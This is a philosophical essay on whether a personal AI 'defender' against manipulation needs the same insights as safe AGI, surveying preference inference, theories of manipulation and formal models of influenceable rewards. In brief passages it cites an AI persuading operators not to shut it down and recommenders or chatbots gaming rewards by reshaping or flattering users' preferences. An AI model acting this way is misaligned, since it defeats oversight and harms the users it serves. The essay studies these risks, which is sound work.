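If Ruth wants the advertisements, her defender should let the diet plan through, but on either of the other accounts it should block the plan. Ten thousand more observations of the same kind would give a more precise value for the 0.75 but wouldn't rule out any of the three accounts. The account with a negative β takes the one in which she wants the advertisements and reverses the sign of both her wants and her way of acting on them. It sounds absurd, but the builders would have to supply the assumption that nobody is that perverse, because the data don't contain it.

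*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. A system that picks a reward function and maximises it risks a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

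More varied observations don't solve this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her rewards, up to a constant, but the proof assumes that her choices are optimal apart from noise. Suppose the builders find that Ruth opens diet advertisements at night and asks for fewer of them in the morning. This shows that she is inconsistent, but to call the night-time choice the mistake, they need a view about which of the two better reflects what is good for her.

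Scientists often use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that Occam's razor doesn't help. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then −p combined with −R gives the same behaviour as p combined with R. The program needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so an account of Ruth and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some silly accounts are also simple, such as one in which Ruth wants nothing and acts by rote, and another in which she wants precisely whatever she does and never errs.

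They also conjecture that the account we would consider reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to contain a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Critics have objected that this proves too much, since similar reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. I think the objection has some force, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account, which rests on a proof. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But Ruth's defender has to act on what she wants, and the two accounts call for opposite actions.

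The reversed account can describe an ordinary person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and each explains the call. Her friends could probably tell which was hers from what they know about people.

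Armstrong and Mindermann call that sort of knowledge normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which wants are likely, and about what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observation alone. Rawat and Rust report that economists have inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves, because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Nobody can assume anything so definite about Ruth and her diet. Her opinion about which clicks were mistakes would be useful evidence, but people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions.

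Recent methods mostly rely on some assumptions and estimate the rest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models (2026)* estimates the preferences of language models, not people, together with a fixed list of failings, including lapses, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating earlier choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality (2026)* varies β to allow for bias in the human feedback that developers use to train models. When β is near zero, a click is about equally likely whatever Ruth wants, so it is weak evidence of her preferences. These methods could make a defender much better, but somebody still has to decide which of Ruth's responses are failings. Somebody would have to make the same decision for an AGI that learned its values from human behaviour, so here the two projects do share a problem, as Kamyshev claimed.

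### Settling for harm avoidance

Perhaps a defender needs only to recognise harm, just as a lifeguard can rescue swimmers without a theory of the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "negative" alignment, which keeps AI from behaving harmfully, from "positive" alignment, which would make it support human flourishing. They want more work on the positive kind, but they accept that avoiding harm is easier, and that people can measure and justify it whatever their values. Kamyshev partly concedes this, because he thinks people can agree more easily on which accounts of a human being are wrong than on which is right.

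This works for part of Ruth's evening. If she once had an eating disorder, nearly everyone would call the diet advertisement harmful, even people who disagree about almost everything else. But harm depends on a comparison. A defender told only to minimise the harm done by messages would do best to hide all of them. To prevent that, its builders must count what Ruth loses when she doesn't read the essay or the letter. They are then weighing up what makes her life go well, which they had hoped to avoid.

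Restricting the task to avoiding harm makes both projects easier, but it lowers the standard much further for AGI. Safe AGI has to avoid catastrophe, and nobody needs a theory of welfare to label human extinction as bad. The difficult cases for Ruth's defender are mild ones, such as an advertisement that leaves her a little less content with her body. A machine could misjudge many such cases without causing a catastrophe, unless it pursued its slightly wrong view of her good with great power. The defender therefore has to make finer judgements than AGI strictly needs. This weakens the claim that they need the same insight, although the defender is still not easy to build.

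### Letting the user write the rules

Ruth could also write the rules herself. She might block weight-loss advertising unless she has asked for help with her weight, and check a list of hidden messages every Sunday. If she finds the essay there, she can change the rule that hid it. Laukkonen and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, where a person authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, over one where somebody else defines them.

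This solves most of the political problem. A monk and a stockbroker can run the same software with different rules, and neither has to persuade the other. It also means the labels don't have to be right the first time. Spizzirri thinks fixed rules are often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, but become dangerous when people stop revising them while an autonomous system changes the world they were written for. A defender that can only hide messages, and that lets Ruth see what it has hidden, is a limited tool of the first kind.

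That leaves Kamyshev's worry that a hostile system may already have shaped Ruth's idea of harm, and with it her revisions. Spizzirri describes an assistant that must get its users' consent before it takes important actions. Its training favoured winning their trust, so they grow attached to it and start to approve things they would once have refused. A defender could influence Ruth in the same way, and so could an advertiser's chatbot that persuaded her to relax her rules. Kamyshev also wanted his defender to protect children, which is harder because a parent would write the rules and the child would live under someone else's idea of what is good for her.

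The counterpart for AGI is corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from the people in charge, but it is much harder to rely on. Ruth loses little if a hidden essay isn't recovered until Sunday, whereas some of an AGI's mistakes might be irreversible, and it could act faster than anyone could review. Its actions would also affect people who didn't help write its rules, so the political problem returns. User-written rules therefore remove a large part of the defender's problem but only a small part of AGI's, which is evidence that Kamyshev's argument from labels overstates what the two have in common.

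### Borrowing judgement from language models

Instead of collecting labels, someone building a defender in 2026 might give a language model a description of Ruth, show it each message, and ask whether to pass the message on. People have written a great deal about insecurity, pushy salesmen and friends who give bad advice, and a model trained on that text has presumably learned many of the assumptions people use to understand one another. The theorem about planners and rewards doesn't rule this out, because it applies to behaviour that comes without any assumptions about how to interpret it, and people often interpret behaviour when they write about it.

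There is little direct evidence that such judgement is good enough. Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4 some of the same questions as their human readers, about the emotions, political leaning and hostility to opponents of each tweet's author. The results broadly agreed. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was, but those questions were about the tweets, and a model that can recognise an angry tweet may still be unable to judge whether Ruth would be better off reading it.

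A model's judgement may also lean towards what its user already thinks. *From Observation to Intervention (2026)* describes how models that aim for immediate human approval come to mirror a user's initial assumptions. A defender with this fault would be too lenient with messages that agreed with Ruth and too suspicious of the essay, where she most needs an independent opinion. The paper proposes intervening to draw out people's preferences, using techniques designed to corrupt a learner's rewards. A defender might do something similar by varying what Ruth sees and watching how she responds, but it would then be experimenting on the person it is supposed to protect.

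If borrowed judgement is good enough for Ruth, Kamyshev's argument from labels fails, because her defender will work even though nobody can state what the model has learned about harm. An AGI built from similar models could draw on the same knowledge, so its developers might not need to write down a theory of human welfare either. They would still have to make sure that the AGI acted on what it knew, since con men often understand very well what would harm their victims and harm them anyway.

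## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence?

Suppose Ruth's friend knows a new job would suit her, and gets her to take it by inventing a rumour of redundancies at her present firm. Ruth loves the job, but most people would say her friend wronged her. So even a defender that knew exactly what was good for Ruth would still need a way to tell manipulation from legitimate influence, which gives a person no grounds for complaint.

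Safe AGI also seems to need a way to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. A personal defender has to judge what other people and their machines do to its user, while an AGI has to judge its own behavior, because it will influence everyone who talks to it, whether or not anybody planned that. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) notes, for example, that an AI might persuade its operators to connect it to other computers, or talk them out of shutting it down. He thinks that worries about the misuse of present systems and about future catastrophes overlap here.

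### Hidden influence

On one influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) contrasts it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the target knows what is happening and still makes the decision. A manipulator influences the target's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without the target being aware of it, or prevents that awareness by upsetting assumptions that are normally reliable. The manipulator must also intend the influence to stay hidden.

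But people never see everything that influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that a smoker needs only a rough idea of why the warnings are there and how they are meant to affect her. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would have been hidden in the sense that matters for manipulation.

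By that standard the charity has done nothing wrong, because Ruth knows why a charity shows her a crying child. The diet advertisement fails because she won't guess that software fitted its wording to her. It also exploits a weakness and targets her personally. Susser and colleagues list these and hiddenness as marks of a manipulative practice, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this criterion flags some legitimate influence as manipulation and misses some real manipulation. Which legitimate influence it flags depends on what has to stay hidden. If Ruth only has to be unaware that a machine wrote the words, then her friend counts as manipulating her by asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter to her.

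The misses are harder to fix. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though nobody can fail to notice them. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one.

Susser and colleagues reply that influence isn't manipulation if it is open. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. In their view, your friends have coerced you if you can't resist, but if you can resist and don't, you have made your own decision, though for a bad reason. They say the same about a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee who wants to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion openly tempts him to drink.

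This is consistent but hard to accept. Many people would call that employee a manipulator, and an alcoholic's power to resist comes in degrees. Whether he counts as a manipulator matters less to Ruth's defender than to a philosopher, since Ruth may want protection from such a colleague either way. But a defender whose only rule concerned hidden influence would need another rule for open pressure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a common and striking feature of manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, also describes manipulation as "often" covert.

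### Getting around reason

Another common claim, that manipulation bypasses reason, fits almost no influence in ordinary life if taken strictly. The influence would have to change behaviour without any input from deliberation, as a subliminal message to drink Coke would if such messages worked. None of Ruth's four messages does that, and neither does nagging or emotional blackmail.

Loosely defined, manipulation is influencing someone by anything other than rational argument. This definition is far too broad because it includes legitimate influences, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of a graphic film about texting while driving, an appeal to the Golden Rule, and dressing well for an interview. Tarsney adds the example of trust. If a doctor is so reliable that Ruth follows her advice without thinking about it, the doctor has arguably bypassed Ruth's deliberation,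 but Ruth has nothing to complain about.

A natural way to fix the account is to count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that pity for a starving child is a rational response to a famine. But then someone has to decide which emotions are fitting, and that is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a better version. On his view, a manipulator exploits his target's reasoning by deliberately interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This explains what was wrong with the invented rumour, because Ruth took a good job for a bad reason. The encyclopedia's objection is that there are several kinds of reason, and Renzo's account gives different results for each. If Ruth has a moral reason to give to famine relief and a selfish reason to keep her money,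 the charity's photograph may help her respond to one and make it harder for her to respond to the other.

### Causing a mistake

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation by the state the manipulator tries to produce. It proposes that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make hers fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice at hand. On this account, the charity doesn't manipulate Ruth if her distress is in proportion to the famine, but the diet advertisement does if it makes her ashamed of a body that gives her no reason for shame.

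In Noggle's account, the ideals are those the influencer accepts, so a zealot who spreads falsehoods he sincerely believes is mistaken but isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which influence is manipulative only if the belief is actually false or the emotion is out of place.

Nagging is a problem for this account as well, because a parent who gives in to it need not believe anything false. Noggle replies in *Manipulation* (2025) that such pressure works only when the target acts against her own better judgement, which is itself a mistake, so pressure and trickery both work by causing mistakes. But this may not be true of all such pressure, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have weighed the costs sensibly.

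Honest argument can also become a kind of pressure. Ruth's friend might write to her every evening for a month, always truthfully and with good arguments, although Ruth has asked her to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case as excessive but not manipulative. It also cites Michael Cholbi's observation that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. So the same letters could either persuade Ruth or exhaust her until she gives in, and giving in from exhaustion would be the sort of mistake that Noggle describes.

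Ruth asked for the letters to stop, so her defender can hold them back without deciding whether they were manipulation or legitimate influence.

### What Ruth would endorse on reflection

Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI-generated text than the one people apply to each other. People tolerate slanted advertising partly because human beings are roughly equal in their ability to mislead. An AI may be able to do serious harm just by choosing which truths to tell, and it can write to millions of people individually. Tarsney judges text by its effect on the reader rather than by what the AI believes or intends, because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions.

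The effect needs something to be compared with. Tarsney decides against comparing it with the truth or with what is objectively good for the reader. An AI that had to lead people to correct beliefs might hide evidence of side effects so that they rightly concluded vaccines were safe. His comparison is with what the reader herself would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, which means that:

- she has seen all the available information relevant to the question or choice, and
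- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

These conditions are deliberately modest. "Available" information is what humanity as a whole can get at, such as records on the public internet. The reader has limited time, and Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from the information. Researchers can put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and see what they conclude. Nobody can find out what a perfectly rational reader who knew everything would think, so developers who used that standard would end up substituting their own opinions for hers.

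A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse after reading everything and thinking it over. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the policy she supports does harm, but would say 60 per cent after that reading and reflection. An essay is deceptive if it moves her estimate below 30 per cent or above 90 per cent, because she is then further from 60 than when she started, but not if it leaves her anywhere in between.

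A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to make Ruth choose an option that, from semi-ideal conditions, she would consider worse for someone in her actual circumstances than the option she would have chosen if nobody had said anything. The definition refers to her actual circumstances because the right choice can depend on how much she knows. A Ruth who had read every study of the diet might see no need to ask a doctor about it, but she could still think that the actual Ruth, who has read none of them, ought to ask one.

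### The four messages again

The table gives each account's answer to whether the message manipulates Ruth. "Strictly" and "loosely" refer to the two ways of understanding "bypassing reason".

| Message | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty state of mind | Semi-ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's appeal | No. She can tell what the photograph is for | Strictly no, loosely yes | No, if her distress suits the need | Only if she would, on reflection, rather not have given |
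| Diet advertisement | Yes. She can't tell why it has that wording | Strictly no, loosely yes | Yes, if it causes unwarranted shame | Only if she would, on reflection, rather not have bought the plan |
| Political essay | No | No | No | Only if she would keep her old view after seeing all the evidence |
| Friend's letter | Not unless the friend is hiding something, such as a fee | Strictly no, loosely yes if it plays on their friendship | Not unless the friend doubts her own advice | Only if she would, on reflection, rather have stayed in her job |

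The hidden-influence account comes closest to what most people would want the defender to do. It also has trouble with the fewest of these messages, partly because none of them uses open pressure.

Tarsney's account gives the oddest result for the essay. Suppose Ruth is so loyal to the policy that she would reason badly about the full evidence and go on supporting it. If a sound essay makes her doubt the policy for an evening, it has moved her away from what she would endorse after seeing all the evidence, so it counts as deceptive, and as manipulative if it changes her vote. Tarsney could avoid this by requiring Ruth to reason well, but then somebody would have to decide what good reasoning is, and he deliberately left such a standard out of his account. He might reply that the case is rare, since information and time usually help.

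The letter raises a different problem. If the friend will collect a fee when Ruth joins her firm, Ruth would certainly want to know. But a private deal isn't information that humanity has access to, so Ruth wouldn't know about the fee in semi-ideal conditions either, and she might endorse the move because she doesn't know. It would be easy to add whatever the sender knows to the information Ruth receives, but the test would then depend on facts about the sender's mind, which Tarsney designed it to avoid. He wrote the test for AI-generated text, though, and doesn't propose applying it to friends.

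### Manipulation towards the truth

The accounts disagree most sharply about manipulating people for their own good. In a second martini example from Susser and colleagues, you plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and stay sober, without knowing that anyone arranged for you to see them.

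Susser and colleagues say that your friends have manipulated you, because they secretly brought their own purposes into your decision. On Tarsney's account they haven't, because you would endorse staying sober. Noggle's account also implies that they haven't, provided the articles are true and your worry about your weight isn't excessive.

Tarsney says that what matters is whether people arrive at beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. He cares about the outcome more than the process, but he applies the test to one question at a time, so a good outcome on one question doesn't excuse a lie about another. When Ruth's friend gets her into a job that suits her by inventing a rumour that her present firm plans redundancies, the rumour isn't manipulative with respect to the job, but it is deceptive with respect to the firm's plans. The test permits covert steering only if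 it is truthful and leads towards something the person would endorse.

The difference may not matter much for one evening's drinking, but it matters more for an AGI. An AGI could choose which true articles a billion people see, to guide each of them towards choices they would endorse on reflection. It would pass Tarsney's test, but many of those people would probably still object if they found out. Anyone who shares that objection needs a condition about hiddenness for safe AGI, even if a defender could manage without one.

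### Notes in the margin

Nobody could test AI systems against the semi-ideal standard by hand on a large scale. Evaluators would have to measure what many people believed about many questions before reading the AI's output, after reading it, and after doing proper research. Tarsney expects this to take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and developers can produce new variants cheaply.

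He therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI models that read AI-generated statements, assess how misleading they are, and add context a reader would want. To train one, researchers could first have people investigate a set of questions at length and record their final beliefs. They would then reward the model for notes that brought other readers to the same beliefs without the long investigation. This would be expensive, but it would be needed only about once per generation of AI. A cheaper method is to have human judges look into each statement themselves and score the model's notes for helpfulness.

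A law could require the notes, the industry could agree to attach them, or a charity could offer them as a browser plug-in. The same systems could keep records on models and companies and flag those that regularly mislead people.

Tarsney would support them with three disclosure rules. AI-generated text would have to identify the exact model that wrote it, include the prompt, and include the model's full, unedited output. Ruth could then open a note on the diet advertisement and read what trials of the plan had found. If the advertiser had told the model to play on readers' worries about their weight, she could read that too, and much of the influence would no longer be hidden. In this case, a scheme built on one account of manipulation would also satisfy another.

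The notes leave the message in place. Tarsney calls the approach "minimal paternalism" because it answers doubtful speech with more speech. This suits a defender that will often be wrong, because a mistaken note on the political essay harms Ruth far less than hiding the essay would. He would also put notes on all AI-generated content, so that nobody could use the notes selectively against opinions they disliked.

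The scheme works only if the notes are accurate and the people whose judgements train the system are politically balanced. Tarsney suggests using a random sample of the population. Context also corrects beliefs better than it curbs impulses. Ruth might read at eleven at night that the diet plan doesn't work, believe it, and buy the plan anyway.

Tarsney hopes the same systems could supervise conversations between people and AI agents with goals of their own, as one layer of protection among several. If that worked, it would support Kamyshev, since a single idea about misleading people would serve both a browser plug-in and the control of dangerous AI. Tarsney says this supervision wouldn't replace the work of making such agents trustworthy.

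### If there is no definition to find

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. The relevant features include an intention to operate a person like a mechanism, the use of their psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, effects they don't want, and departure from what people expect in the situation. The diet advertisement has most of these features. The charity's appeal has perhaps one or two, and the essay has only the effect that Ruth didn't want.

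The dispute continues. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned a September 2026 issue made up of four articles by Noggle and Cohen.

If Cohen is right, manipulation has no exact definition, so neither project can need one. Both could still use the list of features, but someone would have to decide how much each feature counts. If a model learned that from labelled examples, the result would be engineering rather than a mathematical or philosophical insight.

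Lawmakers already manage without an exact definition. The wording that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 for the EU's AI Act, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* quotes, would ban AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban would apply only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The wording doesn't define "manipulative", but the other conditions limit the ban to serious cases, where people who disagree about the word can mostly agree on whether the ban applies. Of Ruth's four messages, only the diet advertisement comes close to meeting these conditions, and only if the diet could really hurt her. A personal defender has to deal with milder cases than a court does, so limiting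 the rule to serious cases helps it less.

### Is a craving part of Ruth?

Kamyshev's example of gut bacteria that cause Ruth's cravings raises the question of what counts as part of a person. The bacteria are physically inside Ruth and so part of her, but a doctor would remove them if they acted more like parasites than partners. Someone who studies behaviour might attribute everything Ruth does to her, regardless of the bacteria, while someone concerned with responsibility would ask whether we can blame her for eating what the bacteria made her crave. Kamyshev also asks what it is like to make a choice while knowing the bacteria influenced it, and whether a feeling of control should settle what belongs to the self. He wants to know which of these views, if any, is the most correct, and why.

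For most messages, a working definition of manipulation doesn't have to answer this. Suppose bacteria make Ruth crave sugar in the evenings, and a chocolate company's software notices the pattern and times its advertisements to match. If Ruth doesn't know this is happening, the company is using hidden influence on her, wherever the craving comes from. On Noggle's account, what matters is whether she has reason to want what she craves, and the craving's origin doesn't decide that. Tarsney's account leaves the matter to Ruth. In semi-ideal conditions she still has her bacteria, but she also has the research on them and time to think. She can then treat the craving as her own wish or as a nuisance, and another person with the same bacteria might decide differently.

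Reflection doesn't settle the question when the influence has lasted long enough to change the person reflecting. Semi-ideal conditions give Ruth information and time, but they leave her values as they are. If ten years of news feeds have led her to despise half the country, she may read everything, think carefully, and endorse a message that reinforces her contempt. The message would then pass the test because the feeds had changed her values. A defender that used her values from ten years ago would make the opposite mistake of treating everything she has learned since then as damage. Avoiding both mistakes requires distinguishing the changes that were Ruth's own development from those that were done to her, which is Kamyshev's harder problem of telling a parasitic idea from a beneficial one.

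Tarsney's conditions offer a partial solution. If there were public evidence about what the feeds did to people, Ruth would see it, and people sometimes give up an attitude when they learn how they acquired it.

Philosophers of free will discuss a more extreme version, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this "global manipulation" from everyday manipulation and notes that few people have explored how the two are related. Kamyshev fears that AI will alter people by small steps, each of them acceptable, which would fall somewhere between the two. Safe AGI has a greater need than Ruth's defender to determine whether such gradual change is manipulation, because her defender works on one evening's messages and she can switch it off, whereas an AGI might talk to most of humanity for decades.

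### What a machine would have to know

A machine can check the text of a message for some things, such as falsehoods or emotional language. But from the text alone, it could apply little more than the loose version of bypassing reason, which would lead it to flag the charity.

To apply the hidden-influence account fully, a machine would need to know what the sender intended and what Ruth understood. Susser and colleagues admit that this evidence may be impossible to get. They point out that an attempt has to work to count as manipulation, just as Ruth has to believe a lie to be deceived by it. For practical purposes, they look at manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A defender could often recognise such a strategy if it knew how the sender picked the message, for instance from records of the data an advertiser used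 to target Ruth.

Noggle's original account depends on what the sender considers a faulty state of mind, but there may be no suitable sender. Perhaps nobody at the diet company ever thought about Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that works almost exactly like Kamyshev's news feed. One response is to deny that manipulation requires intent, as Michael Klenk does when he defines it as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. The feed fits this definition well, and an investigator could establish that from how the system selects its content. An objective version of Noggle's account also makes the sender's mind irrelevant, but it requires the machine to judge for itself whether Ruth's belief is false or her emotion out of place.

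Ruth's defender could apply Tarsney's account without knowing anything about the sender, but it would need to know what Ruth would conclude after seeing the evidence and thinking it over. It can't wait for her to do that with every message, so it would have to predict her conclusion.

An account that depends on how the sender chose the message is easier to apply to an AGI one has built than to a stranger's advertisement. The developers of an AGI can read its instructions, study how they trained it and, to a limited extent, examine its internal workings. Ruth's defender can do none of this to an advertiser's software unless something like Tarsney's disclosure rules forces the advertiser to cooperate. Neither the developers nor the defender can observe Ruth's considered judgement, so a theory that explained how to predict it would help both. Such a theory is the best candidate for a shared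 insight from the philosophers, though a model might also learn to make the predictions without giving anyone a theory.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. It reviews definitions based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system's incentives are the easiest of these to define mathematically, and using them would mean developers didn't have to guess at the system's intentions.

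## Can manipulation be defined in mathematics?

A mathematical definition would have an advantage over the philosophers' accounts, because the developers of an AGI could apply it to their own system, and Ruth's defender could apply it to an advertiser's, without having to argue about what "manipulation" means. Kamyshev wanted something like this when he asked for a way to measure the difference between proper and improper changes to behaviour. There are several candidate definitions, and work on them has shown why the task is hard.

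### Four things to measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses how researchers might measure incentives, intent, covertness and harm in systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. The diet company's software has one if it scores a point for every sale and if making women unhappy with their bodies sells more plans. An investigator needs to know the whole training set-up as well as the reward, because a language model can also learn to manipulate by imitating the novels and web pages it was trained on. But a system with an incentive to influence people may not manipulate them, since it may never discover the behaviour that would increase its reward. The influence may also not be bad. For example, software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises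 has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, which it must do to be useful.

Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Under one definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Applying this definition requires knowing the system's expectations and goals, which an investigator cannot read directly from a language model.

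Researchers could measure covertness by asking Ruth whether she noticed the system's influence, but the question may prompt her to say yes, and the system's designers may not know what it is doing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the ideas of incentive, intent and covertness to the Act, and treats covertness as a useful proxy that can backfire if regulators rely on it alone.

Whether a system harmed someone usually depends on how they would have turned out without it. For a news feed, "without it" could mean posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed, or no social media at all. If Ruth moves to the right politically with the feed but would have moved to the left without it, we can't determine by measurement whether the feed harmed her.

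Combining the four would narrow the definition, but it would still include harm, which involves a value judgement. The more ambitious approach is to build a person's changing wants into the mathematics from the start.

### A recommender that changes what Ruth likes

Much AI research describes a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns each step a number, and the system tries to make the total large. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that what people want never changes.

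Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything in a person that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions now change both the world and the person, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

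In an example with invented numbers, a recommender will show Ruth two videos. She starts with taste A, for gardening, but seeing a dieting video permanently gives her taste B, for dieting. With taste A, she values a gardening video at 4 and a dieting video at −4. With taste B, she values them at 0 and 10. The recommender's total score therefore depends on whether taste A or taste B is used to value the videos.

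| Videos shown | Scored by her initial taste | Scored by her taste at each moment | Scored by her final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Gardening, dieting | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Dieting, gardening | −4 + 4 = 0 | −4 + 0 = −4 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Dieting, dieting | −4 − 4 = −8 | −4 + 10 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Ruth's initial taste favours gardening, and her final taste favours dieting by a wide margin. The moment-by-moment score narrowly favours gardening, but only because the series is short. With three videos, gardening throughout scores 12 and dieting throughout scores −4 + 10 + 10 = 16, so annoying Ruth once to change her taste gives the higher total.

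Existing systems roughly correspond to these columns. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on a long run of clicks use the moment-by-moment score, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final score, because people rate a response after it has affected them. A developer who first learns a person's preferences and then trains a system to satisfy them over a long period uses the initial score.

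Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid choosing a column by treating Ruth's taste as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes it into account. They say this either leaves the choice open or makes it implicitly, usually in favour of the moment-by-moment score. That score assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Ruth. If it doesn't, we have no good reason to let the 10 outweigh the −4.

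### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Most people would say the recommender shouldn't turn Ruth into a dieter. But suppose B is instead a taste for history, which bored her until a good documentary changed her mind. Every number in the table could stay the same, yet many people would now be glad the recommender showed her the documentary.

Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with identical states, actions, probabilities and rewards. In the first, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he hates now but would want to keep seeing if he became a believer. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa, which she resents while she is tired but wants once she has energy. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right.

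This counts heavily against a purely formal definition of manipulation, whoever wants to use it. One could object that the descriptions leave out too much, and that a fuller model would include whatever distinguishes conspiracy theories from exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that anyone could in practice elicit everything relevant from people. Even if someone could, the extra detail would help only if we already knew which details make a change of mind legitimate. We would then be using mathematics to express a theory of legitimate influence that came from elsewhere.

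### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with someone whose wants can change.

| Notion | What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High scores from the person's taste at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | High scores from her taste at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
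| Initial reward | High scores from her taste at the start | It can lock her into old wants, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | High scores from the tastes she would have had without the system | It can't help her do better than her natural course, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time scores, without altering how her tastes develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
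| Myopic reward | A high score for the present step alone | It can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | High scores from one taste chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no version of her considers worse than doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The initial score can, surprisingly, give a system a reason to change what people want, even though the score ignores those changes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. If his AI assistant motivates him to start, he will hate the life. A system that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

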